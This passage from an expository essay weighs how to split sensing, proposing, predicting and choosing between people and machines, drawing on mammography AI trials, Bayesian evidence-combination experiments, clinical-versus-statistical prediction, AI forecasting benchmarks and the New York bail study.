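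The comparison was not quite even, because Einhorn fitted the formula to survival times, while the pathologists were rating severity, which is not the same as estimating how long a patient will live. The study also covers only part of sensing. The patients already had a diagnosis, so it did not test who would notice that something was wrong. It supports leaving perception to people, as the Fitts list did, and having a machine combine the evidence, as Edwards had proposed. Statistical formulas have also beaten experts at prediction in many other fields.

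Separating perception from combination is harder than the design suggests. Dawes and colleagues ask whether an overall impression of a case should count as one more input for the formula or a judgment that already combines several inputs. A pathologist's rating of a single feature may also combine several things he sees on the slide.

### AI in breast screening

Breast screening requires radiologists to look for rare cases over long periods. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram to reduce missed cancers.

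The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the second group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. According to *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, on the Australian medical news site AusDoc, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. A radiologist saw every mammogram, and the AI's score determined which ones received a second reading.

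The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis, summarised in the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

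| Result | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | baseline |

The trial was designed to test whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it showed that it would not. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI lowers the rate, despite AusDoc's headline.

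The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers had not yet come to light in the other group. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European position paper suggests the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would give a firmer answer.

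The share of false alarms was much smaller than in the earlier example. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women. With AI support, the radiologists recalled 22 women per 1,000 and found cancer in 6.1 of them, or about 28%. With standard reading, they recalled 20 per 1,000 and found cancer in 5.1, or about 26%. The share of false alarms was smaller because cancer was several times more common than the example's one case in 1,000, and only 1.5% of screened women in either group had a false positive, against the example's 5%.

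The trial compared two complete arrangements, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the highlighted areas and how much from directing second readings to the riskiest cases. Other researchers have given AI a larger part in sensing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference for a decision, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

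### Deciding what counts as a problem

The National Academies define a signal as "a predesignated stimulus event", meaning that somebody specified it before the watch began. Mackworth told his participants to report skips, and the MASAI researchers counted breast cancers. Detection theory measures how well a watcher finds the specified events, but not whether they were the right events to look for.

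A program that watches the reservoir's water level will not report that the dam is leaking or that farmers downstream have complained about the water's smell. Lowering its threshold would not help, because the program has no data on either problem. Its hit rate counts only dangerous rises in the water level, so an auditor could see a hit rate of 99% and still not learn about the leak.

The definition of a real case matters as much as the list of things to watch. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of prisoners whom the Pennsylvania parole board released in the late 1970s. The board classed about a quarter of them as "failures" within a year, a term that covered both people who had committed new crimes and people who had broken a technical condition of their parole. A formula that predicted "failure" would treat the two groups alike unless somebody separated them first.

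The psychologist Robyn Dawes left this part of the work to people. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) argues that a human judge should have no role in predicting an outcome from information that can be coded as numbers, except perhaps "deciding which variables should be included in the input". The exception matters because Einhorn's formula, for example, could give a useless feature almost no weight, but it could not add a tenth feature that the pathologists had never thought to rate.

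An engineer could instead have a program flag anything unusual in its records. The program might catch problems that nobody had listed, but somebody would still have to choose what to record and how large a departure from normal should trigger an alarm. It would also miss problems that have lasted long enough to look normal, such as a water level that has been too high for ten years.

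## Proposing: who generates the alternatives

An alarm at the reservoir alerts the operator that the water is rising, but a person or machine still has to propose possible responses. Machines can easily generate long lists of options, so the case for having them do this depends partly on how useful a longer list is.

### What a longer menu is worth

Suppose that the quality of possible options follows a bell curve and that each new option is independent of the others. A person who takes the only option available can expect average quality. A person who can recognise the best of several does better:

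| Number of options | Expected quality of the best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Each added option adds less than the one before. Going from one option to five adds 1.16 standard deviations, and the next 95 together add only 1.35.

These figures assume that the options have nothing in common and that the chooser always spots the best one. If the options share a correlation c in quality, the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − c). Correlated options have part of their quality in common, such as a flaw that affects all of them, and picking one over another changes only the rest. If the chooser's ratings are imperfect, the gain also shrinks by a factor of r, the correlation between the ratings and the true quality of the options on the menu. With m as the figure from the table:

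Expected gain = m × √(1 − c) × r

Suppose a town below the dam is collecting flood-defence schemes, and a scheme that is one standard deviation better in quality avoids 10 more units of damage. A good judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, and a weak judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.3. The qualities of near-identical schemes have a correlation of 0.9.

| Menu | Judge | Expected gain |
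|---|---|---|
| 5 independent schemes | good | 9.3 |
| 100 independent schemes | good | 20.1 |
| 100 independent schemes | weak | 7.5 |
| 100 near-identical schemes | good | 6.3 |
| 100 near-identical schemes | weak | 2.4 |

A good judge with five independent schemes does better than a weak judge with 100, and better than a good judge with 100 near-copies.

Reading the schemes also takes time. If examining each one reduces the town's gain by 0.1 units, a good judge does best with 30 to 40 independent schemes, for a net gain of about 13 units. With 100 schemes the net gain falls to about 10 units, less than the town would get with 10 schemes. A weak judge does best with about 15 schemes.

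Quantity can make up for poor average quality, but only if the chooser is good. Suppose a machine writes 100 schemes that are on average 10 units worse than the five a person would write. A perfect judge should still take the machine's menu, which yields 15.1 units above the person's average, against 11.6 from the person's own menu. A weak judge would get 2.5 units below that average from the machine and 3.5 above it from the person. The machine's menu is better only if r is above about 0.74. (If a few schemes are far better than a bell curve allows, long menus are worth more than these figures suggest.)

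### Ashby's amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) made an early case for mechanical generation followed by selection. He argued that ideas are easy to generate because any random source will eventually produce all of them. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, whose 13 symbols can be encoded in 73 binary digits if each is drawn from a set of 50 characters. Ashby calculated that the molecules colliding in a cubic centimetre of air, with their left and right turns read as binary digits, produce this sequence more than 100,000 times a second. A doodling child might also write the equation, but would be just as likely to write that the sum is 2. As the child learns mathematics, he writes fewer equations and more of them are right.

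Ashby therefore proposed connecting a random source to a device that rejects everything until something passes a test. He argued that a designer who specifies only the test can set off a much larger selection than he makes himself, in reply to the objection that the device could select only what its designer had built it to select. In his example, a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to call Green. That choice between two is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits.

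Ashby's homeostat was a machine of four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine changed its internal settings, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until they did. Nobody had worked out beforehand which combinations would succeed. Ashby imagined a larger machine for social problems. People would specify conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and the machine would look for a way of organising society that met them all.

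What Ashby called selection covers both predicting and choosing, since the machine has to determine what each arrangement would lead to and then accept or reject it. People choose only the standard for accepting one. The machine stops at the first arrangement that passes, which may not be the best.

Ashby took seriously the objection that such a search would never end. A problem with 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values, has 100 to the power of 1,000 combinations, far too many for any machine to test. If the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take little more than a day at one a second. That works only if the best value of one component doesn't depend on the others. At the reservoir, the best gate setting may well depend on whether anyone has warned the farms. His other shortcuts were to test a model instead of the real thing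 and to skip regions where experience suggests there is no solution. A machine that skips those regions misses any solution that experience gave no reason to expect.

His argument is strongest where a test is quick and reliable, as with the homeostat's needles. In the formula, r is then close to 1, so a long random menu is valuable. A flood-defence scheme or a research idea may take years to test, and somebody has to rely on ratings until then. Licklider, writing four years later, still left it to people to form hypotheses.

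### Ideas from language models

Experiments have measured the quality and variety of ideas generated by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology, some to write research ideas and others to rate those ideas and a model's without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' averaged 4.84.

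Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the model generated on each topic were distinct. This repetition matters less than it might seem, because the expected best of 200 independent options is about 2.7 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.6 for the best of 4,000. The ratings were a bigger problem, because reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, and guessing would have given 50%.

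In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas, each spending more than 100 hours. When reviewers rated the finished projects, scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. The original ratings were therefore a poor guide to which source had the better ideas. Both experiments used ideas from a 2024 model, so they provide little evidence about the quality of current models' ideas.

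A group's ideas can also be too similar even when each person's options look good. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers rated stories higher when their writers could get ideas from a language model, but those stories were more similar to one another.

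### AI tools and the range of science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for a similar pattern in 41.3 million natural-science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it identified 310,957 (0.75%). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

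To measure variety, Hao and colleagues used another program to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. It depends heavily on one unusual paper per sample, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, of how evenly papers spread over topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suggest that scientists using AI gather around popular problems instead of opening new fields.

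The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a drop in the number of topics covered by science as a whole. Fewer than one paper in 100 uses AI, so the overall effect could be much smaller. Scientists were also not randomly assigned to use AI, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

Most of these tools did not propose anything either. The most common were methods for classifying and simplifying data that predate language models. The best explanation Hao and colleagues found for the concentration was data availability, since AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful. A tool that only analyses data can still affect which questions scientists propose by making some much easier to answer than others, as Licklider had found with his own choice of problems.

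### An AI project where machines made most of the proposals

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat AI as a way of searching through combinations and expect its benefits to differ between stages of research. They see strong benefits from design aids such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and subtler ones from tools that generate questions.

Records from one AI project show a similar difference between methods and goals. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of a language model for research and engineering, analyses 769 task records from 56 people who helped build the model. For each decision, participants reported who had proposed the adopted option and who had selected it.

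For the 567 decisions about methods and technical settings, the most common pattern was "AI proposes, human selects", at 55.4%. AI proposed the option in 64.6% of these decisions, and people made the final choice in 85.5%. AI made the final choice in 9.2%, which equals the gap between 64.6% and 55.4%, so AI apparently also proposed the option in those cases. For goals and scope, AI proposed and a person selected in only 16.9% of decisions, and people made the final choice in 93.4%.

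Even the 64.6% overstates how much the machines widened the search. According to *Atria Dawn*, most of their proposals were variations on a direction a researcher had already set, and new workflows still came from researchers prompting the AI agents towards them. The same agent explored much more widely when researchers guided it with their own questions and preferences. Running more agents may not have the same effect, because they may share blind spots. If they do, adding agents increases the number of options in the formula without lowering c.

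All these figures are self-reports by people developing the model, who have an interest in showing both that AI contributes a lot and that people remain in charge. The records don't show how many options each person considered. "Selecting" might mean comparing ten methods or approving the only one offered, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Counting proposals also gives a small change to a setting the same weight as a new training method.

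### Letting a machine shorten the menu

If long lists of options overwhelm people who choose poorly, a machine might help them more by removing options than by adding them. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a system that does this with a statistical guarantee. It is designed for classification tasks, where a person picks the correct label for a case, such as the name of the animal in a photograph.

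The method, conformal prediction, starts with a program that scores every possible label between 0 and 1. The designer runs it on test photographs with known labels and records 1 minus the correct label's score for each photograph. With 99 photographs and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest of these numbers. For a new photograph, the program keeps every label for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8 and the scores are 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for bear, the person may answer only cat or dog. As long as new photographs resemble the test ones, the set will include the correct label about 90% of the time.

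Raising the target for how often the set contains the correct label makes the set longer and the person's task harder, but lowering it means the correct label is missing more often, and then the person cannot choose it. If someone is right 76% of the time without help, and the sets contain the correct label 95% of the time, that person must pick the correct label from 80% of the sets that contain it just to do as well as before.

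Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the idea on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgments about 1,200 photographs in 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the program was right 84.8% of the time. Some participants had to answer from the program's set, while others could also pick "Other" and give a different label. Those who had to stay within the set were more accurate across the range of useful targets, even though the freedom to leave it helps whenever the correct label is missing. People probably left the set too often when it did contain the correct label. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) also reports evidence that people can use such sets well.

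*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested menus of actions rather than labels. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which a fire spreads over a ten-by-ten grid of forest and the player puts out one burning square per turn. An AI program scored the burning squares, and the player could choose only from a menu of those that scored close enough to the best. The menus carried no statistical guarantee, because they came directly from the program's ranking. The researchers varied how close a score had to be, from settings that left the player almost no choice to one that left every burning square available.

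At the best setting, people scored 29.65% better than people playing without restrictions and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. Most of the improvement came from steering people towards squares that the AI would have picked, but the players also contributed something. The 2.31% may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried dozens of settings and reported the best, and the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the true gain.

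Average accuracy can also rise while some individual cases get worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines cases in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong because of the restriction. Suppose a doctor would diagnose 76 of 100 patients correctly without help and 85 with restricted menus. If the menus exclude the correct diagnosis for three of the original 76, those three patients are worse off even though the doctor is more accurate overall. Using data from two studies with human participants, the paper finds a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm, and it describes a way to keep the average harm below a limit the user sets.

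The experiments used photographs of familiar objects and a simple game, and the participants were paid online volunteers, not doctors or fire chiefs. In both tasks, the full list of options existed before the machine shortened it. The conformal guarantee requires past cases with known answers, which a town choosing its first flood-defence scheme does not have. It also covers only options already on the list, so it cannot supply a missing one such as the partial release.

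## Predicting: who forecasts the results

Once the operator has a list of options, an expert or a program can forecast the results of each. In 1962, Ward Edwards proposed dividing the forecast between people and a computer, with people judging the evidence and the computer combining their judgments. He called this a Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP, and he and his colleagues published tests of it through 1968.

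### How the system combines evidence

The computer uses Bayes's theorem, the rule of probability for revising an opinion when new evidence arrives. For two competing hypotheses, the rule is:

Odds afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ …

Each L is the likelihood ratio of one piece of evidence. Suppose the reservoir staff think a storm is as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Three reports then arrive. The staff judge that a falling barometer is 3 times as likely when a storm is coming as when one is not. They give a ship's report of high winds a ratio of 2 and a radio warning a ratio of 4. The computer multiplies 1 × 3 × 2 × 4 to get odds of 24 to 1, or a probability of 24/25 (96%).

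*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes how a military command could use this method to judge whether an attack was coming. Specialists estimate the ratios for each report, the computer updates the odds, and a commander can overrule odds that seem absurd. Each judgment is small, but with five hypotheses and 100 reports, the specialists have to supply 400 ratios.

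Edwards first planned to ask people for the probability of each report under each hypothesis. Six of the experimenters tried this on 777 invented reports and found it impossible, because irrelevant detail affected every answer. For example, a report that a cake at a diplomatic reception had candied flowers is more probable than a report that it had candied edelweiss, whether or not a war is coming. The extra detail lowers the probability under every hypothesis by the same factor, so the ratio of the probabilities doesn't change.

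Edwards also listed 13 tasks in making a decision and assigned each to people, machines or both. Beforehand, people would recognise the problem, list the possible actions and judge the value of each outcome. When reports came in, people would judge the ratios, and the computer would calculate the probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected value. His experiments tested only the forecasting part.

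### Tests against people who combined the evidence themselves

For the main experiment, Edwards invented a simplified world of 1975 and trained students in its politics, armies and the sensors that monitored them. He kept the 36 who scored highest in a two-hour examination, and 34 of them finished. They worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, satellites and spies, and compared five possible wars with continued peace. One group estimated likelihood ratios for the computer to multiply. The other three groups combined the evidence in their heads and updated their answers as they went. One gave odds, another a probability and the third a fair price for insurance against war. Edwards meant the insurance group's task to resemble how commanders already worked.

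The table shows the typical answers of the other groups when the computer's odds for a war reached 99 to 1.

| What people estimated | Odds for war | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios, which the computer multiplied | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| Probability | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |
| Odds | 4.0 to 1 | 80% |
| Price of insurance | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |

*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) reports that the next best system after probabilistic information processing (PIP) gave odds of 4.5 to 1. The groups largely agreed on which hypothesis the evidence favored, but the evidence moved the PIP group's odds much further.

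Larger odds are not necessarily more accurate. Edwards acknowledged that there were no correct odds to compare with the answers, because the experimenters had made up the reports. Multiplication also magnifies small errors. If 60 reports each have a true ratio of 1.05 and people judge every one to be 1.1, the computer calculates odds of about 300 to 1 when the correct figure is about 19 to 1.

A doctoral experiment by Lawrence Phillips, which Edwards included in the same report, did have correct answers. Phillips counted how often six editors of a student newspaper had used certain pairs of letters at the beginnings and ends of words. The pair "th" was about 12 times as common at the beginning. Each editor estimated these ratios for his own writing. He then saw ten pairs, all drawn from either the beginnings or the ends of words, and estimated the odds that they came from one rather than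 the other. Multiplying the editors' ratios produced far more accurate odds than their direct estimates. The calculated odds were roughly comparable to the correct ones, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. Six editors are a small sample, but this is better evidence for PIP than the war game.

Other tests were less favourable. *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation* (Schum, Goldstein and Southard, 1965) compared people's forecasts in a simulated military threat with a computer's calculations from human estimates. The computer ranked the correct hypothesis first more often, but in the first experiment the probabilities it gave that hypothesis did not differ significantly overall from those people gave. Edwards's own review includes a 1963 bombing study in which PIP did slightly worse than people estimating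 the probabilities directly.

The method also depends on what the people judging the ratios can see. In a follow-up with 11 participants, Edwards showed some of them the computer's current odds as they worked. On a logarithmic scale, this group's final odds moved only about 65% as far as the others' did. Edwards suspected that people who saw the current odds partly adjusted their ratios to produce the odds they wanted, which undid the division of labour.

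### Do people revise their opinions too little?

Edwards thought PIP did better because people are "conservative", meaning they change their opinions in the right direction but not far enough. He and Phillips tested this with bags of poker chips. In some bags 60% of the chips were blue and 40% red, and in others the proportions were reversed. Each blue chip drawn multiplies the odds on a mostly blue bag by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each red chip divides them by 1.5. After 25 more blue draws than red, the odds are about 25,000 to 1. People who saw evidence this strong typically gave a probability between 80% and 90%.

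*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reports that people revised their opinions too much, rather than too little, when each piece of evidence was nearly worthless. Schum and his colleagues also found that people were more certain than unreliable reports justified. PIP cannot always cure overconfidence, because a computer that multiplies exaggerated ratios produces exaggerated odds.

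Some of the apparent conservatism may also come from how researchers asked the question. Kaplan and Newman (1963), in *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, had 18 students work out whether an enemy was bombing military, industrial or civilian targets. PIP generally reached higher probabilities for the correct answer than the students did, and sooner. But the students' direct estimates did not have to add up to 1, and the researchers rescaled them afterwards. A student who gave 0.9 to one target and 0.3 to each of the others would end up with 0.6 for the first. Kaplan and Newman concluded that the rescaling partly explained the low figures. Some students also said they were "quite sure" of a target but gave it a probability of only 0.6 or 0.7.

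In *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, Du Charme (1969) found that participants revised their odds correctly between about 10 to 1 for a hypothesis and 10 to 1 against it, and became too cautious only outside that range. When he set different starting odds, the range moved with them. He concluded that people could judge and combine the evidence but were reluctant to give extreme numbers.

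PIP would still be useful if Du Charme was right, because people would give it moderate ratios and the computer would calculate the total, however extreme. But the case for replacing human judgment would be weaker, because a commander who writes down odds of 5 to 1 may believe, and act on, much stronger odds.

### Overlapping evidence and vague hypotheses

The storm calculation assumes that each report adds new information. Suppose the radio station's warning only repeated the ship's report. The staff gave the warning a ratio of 4 because they thought it was a separate observation, but it adds nothing to the ship's report, so its ratio should be 1. The odds are then 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%, which is lower than the computer's 96%.

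Pieces of evidence can be related to each other without causing this error. Edwards gives the example of an army that cancels all leave while its diplomats go home. The two events tend to occur together because both are more likely before a war. Each can still count in full if, once we know whether war is coming, one event does not make the other more likely. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Edwards (1971), in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, adds that no method of sampling can guarantee it, because two facts may be conditionally independent for one pair of hypotheses and not for another.

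Edwards was especially concerned about conclusions that build on other people's conclusions. For example, a photo interpreter thinks a blob is a tank, an analyst reports that tanks are moving, and a senior analyst announces that an attack is imminent. The interpreter's doubt is lost by the last step, so Edwards expected such systems to be overconfident. A computer can multiply correctly and still produce an overconfident conclusion unless someone specifies which reports share a source.

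Vague hypotheses cause a different problem. The students in the war game had to consider "some other major conflict", a category in which the experimenters had hidden three possible conflicts. Suppose a report of riots is 10 times as probable before a revolution as in peacetime, but no more probable than in peacetime before the other conflicts. If revolution makes up 10% of the category, the ratio for the whole category is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If revolution makes up half of it, the ratio is 5.5. To give the right ratio, a student must know how likely each hidden conflict is, although PIP was supposed to spare him such questions. The computer also cannot add a hypothesis that nobody has proposed.

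### Experts against formulas

PIP relies on expert judgment about every report. A more common approach fits a formula to past cases and applies it to new ones, with no judgment about the individual case. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with experts in predicting outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and return to crime. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

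*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared experts' predictions with those of formulas in 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the others there was little difference. How experienced the experts were made no clear difference to the results. In Einhorn's biopsy study, for example, a formula that used the experts' own observations predicted better than the experts did.

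Even a crude formula can forecast well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared several ways of weighting the same facts. The table shows how closely each set of forecasts matched the results in two of his examples, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Forecast | Graduate students' grades | Psychiatric diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
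| Average human judge | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Formula imitating the judge | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Random weights, with the right signs | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Weights fitted to past cases | 0.57 | 0.46 |

A formula that imitates a judge can do better than the judge because it treats identical cases identically, while a tired or distracted person may not. Equal weights work well because the facts that help prediction are often correlated. If two test scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the first should count twice as much as the second, a formula that counts them equally still gives results that correlate at 0.98 with those of the correct formula. Fitted weights did best for the diagnoses, which had data on 861 patients, but slightly worse than equal weights for the grades, which had data on only 90 students.

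Besides choosing the facts, people have to know whether each one makes the result more or less likely. Only the sizes of the random weights in the table were random, because a person had already decided whether each weight was positive or negative.

### The broken leg

Meehl recognised an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anybody who knows about the injury should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data.

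Bayes's theorem can handle the case if a person supplies the missing ratio. Before the broken leg is considered, the professor's odds of going out are 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is 500 times as likely on an evening when he stays home as on one when he goes out, the odds fall to 9 to 500, a probability of about 2%.

The reply is that experts see too many broken legs. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who can override a formula make more harmful changes than helpful ones. When the broken leg is real, overriding the formula turns a wrong forecast into a right one. When it isn't, overriding replaces a forecast that has a 90% chance of being right with one that has a 10% chance, an average loss of 0.8 correct forecasts. Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if more than 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, of the supposed exceptions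 are real. Experts can check whether they meet that standard by keeping a record of their exceptions.

### Forecasts by language models

Formulas need many similar past cases, which do not exist for questions such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by March. Language models can attempt these questions by reading the news, where they might also notice a rare but decisive fact that a formula would leave out. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, tests models on events that have not yet happened, so no model can have learned the answers in training. It compares the models with the public and with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests.

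The benchmark uses the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better, and someone who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The best models already scored better than the typical member of the public. Extending the trend, the institute expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

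Open contests produced similar results. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants. By then, only the very best human forecasters still had an advantage over machines on such questions. Stronger models have appeared since, so that gap may have narrowed or closed.

### A forecast and the effect of an action

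Even an accurate forecast may not be the one a decision maker needs. PIP uses the same probabilities for every action, as the reservoir table did for the storm. If the action affects the event being forecast, each action needs its own set of probabilities.

Consider a hospital with one nurse who can visit one of two patients after they go home:

| Patient | Chance of returning without a visit | Chance of returning with a visit | Reduction |
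|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

A program that correctly forecasts which patients will return if they aren't visited ranks patient A first, but the nurse would do ten times as much good by visiting patient B. A more accurate forecast of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because it would still leave out the second column.

The hospital's records may not supply that column either. They contain only the results of what the staff did for each patient, not of what they might have done instead. If nurses have always visited the sickest patients, visited patients may return to the hospital more often than others, even if every visit helped.

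*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a program trained on the records of pneumonia patients that predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. The program's forecast could be right for patients who received the usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would deny patients with asthma the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

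Forecasting contests have the same limitation. Most of their questions ask what will happen, while a town choosing a flood defence needs to know what would happen with each scheme. A forecaster can answer separately for each one, but the town will build only one, so nobody can score the answers about the others. (A forecast can also change the event it predicts, if people act on it.)

The most reliable way to learn the effect of an action is to assign it at random. If a hospital chooses by lottery which patients get a visit, the patients who get one and those who don't will be alike on average, so the difference in how often they return to the hospital measures the effect of the visits. When nobody has run such an experiment, researchers sometimes look for a situation that resembles one.

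### Judges and bail in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found such a situation in New York City's courts. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* examines about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. A judge had to decide whether each defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Under state law at the time, which New York has since changed, the judge was supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court.

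The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from facts such as the defendant's age, current charge and any criminal record. The bail decision is unusually well suited to forecasting because a person in jail cannot skip a hearing, so the program needs to estimate only what would happen after release.

But the records show what happened only to the defendants whom judges released. A judge may have jailed someone because of courtroom behaviour that the records leave out, and that person might have been riskier than a released defendant whose recorded details were the same. A program that treats the two alike could look better than the judge only because its mistakes about jailed defendants can't be observed.

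The researchers got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although the courts give them similar cases. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, use the program to find the 10 with the highest predicted risk, and count those 10 as jailed. If 7 of them missed court, then 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80. Both groups have 80 released defendants, and the records show whether each one missed court.

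In the real data, comparisons of this kind favoured the program. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation of the whole system, the program could have reduced missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances.

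The comparison between judges only partly supports the simulated figures. It can test the program's decisions to jail people whom a lenient judge released, but not its decisions to release people whom every judge would jail. For those defendants, the researchers had to estimate outcomes from similar people who had been released. They found that the jailed defendants would have to be much riskier than those similar people for the gains to disappear. The results are still simulated, since no judge used the program.

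The method also covers only two actions. Suppose the court could send defendants a text message before each hearing. Two people might each have a 40% chance of missing court, one because he forgets dates and the other because he plans to leave the state. The message would help only the first, but the program would give both the same score. To find out whom the messages help, the court would have to send them to some defendants chosen at random and compare their attendance with that of the others.

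## Choosing: who weighs the outcomes and commits

In the New York simulation, the courts could have used the same forecasts either to reduce missed hearings or to jail fewer people. To choose between these goals, someone has to decide how many missed hearings are as bad as keeping one person in jail, which can't be worked out from any forecast.

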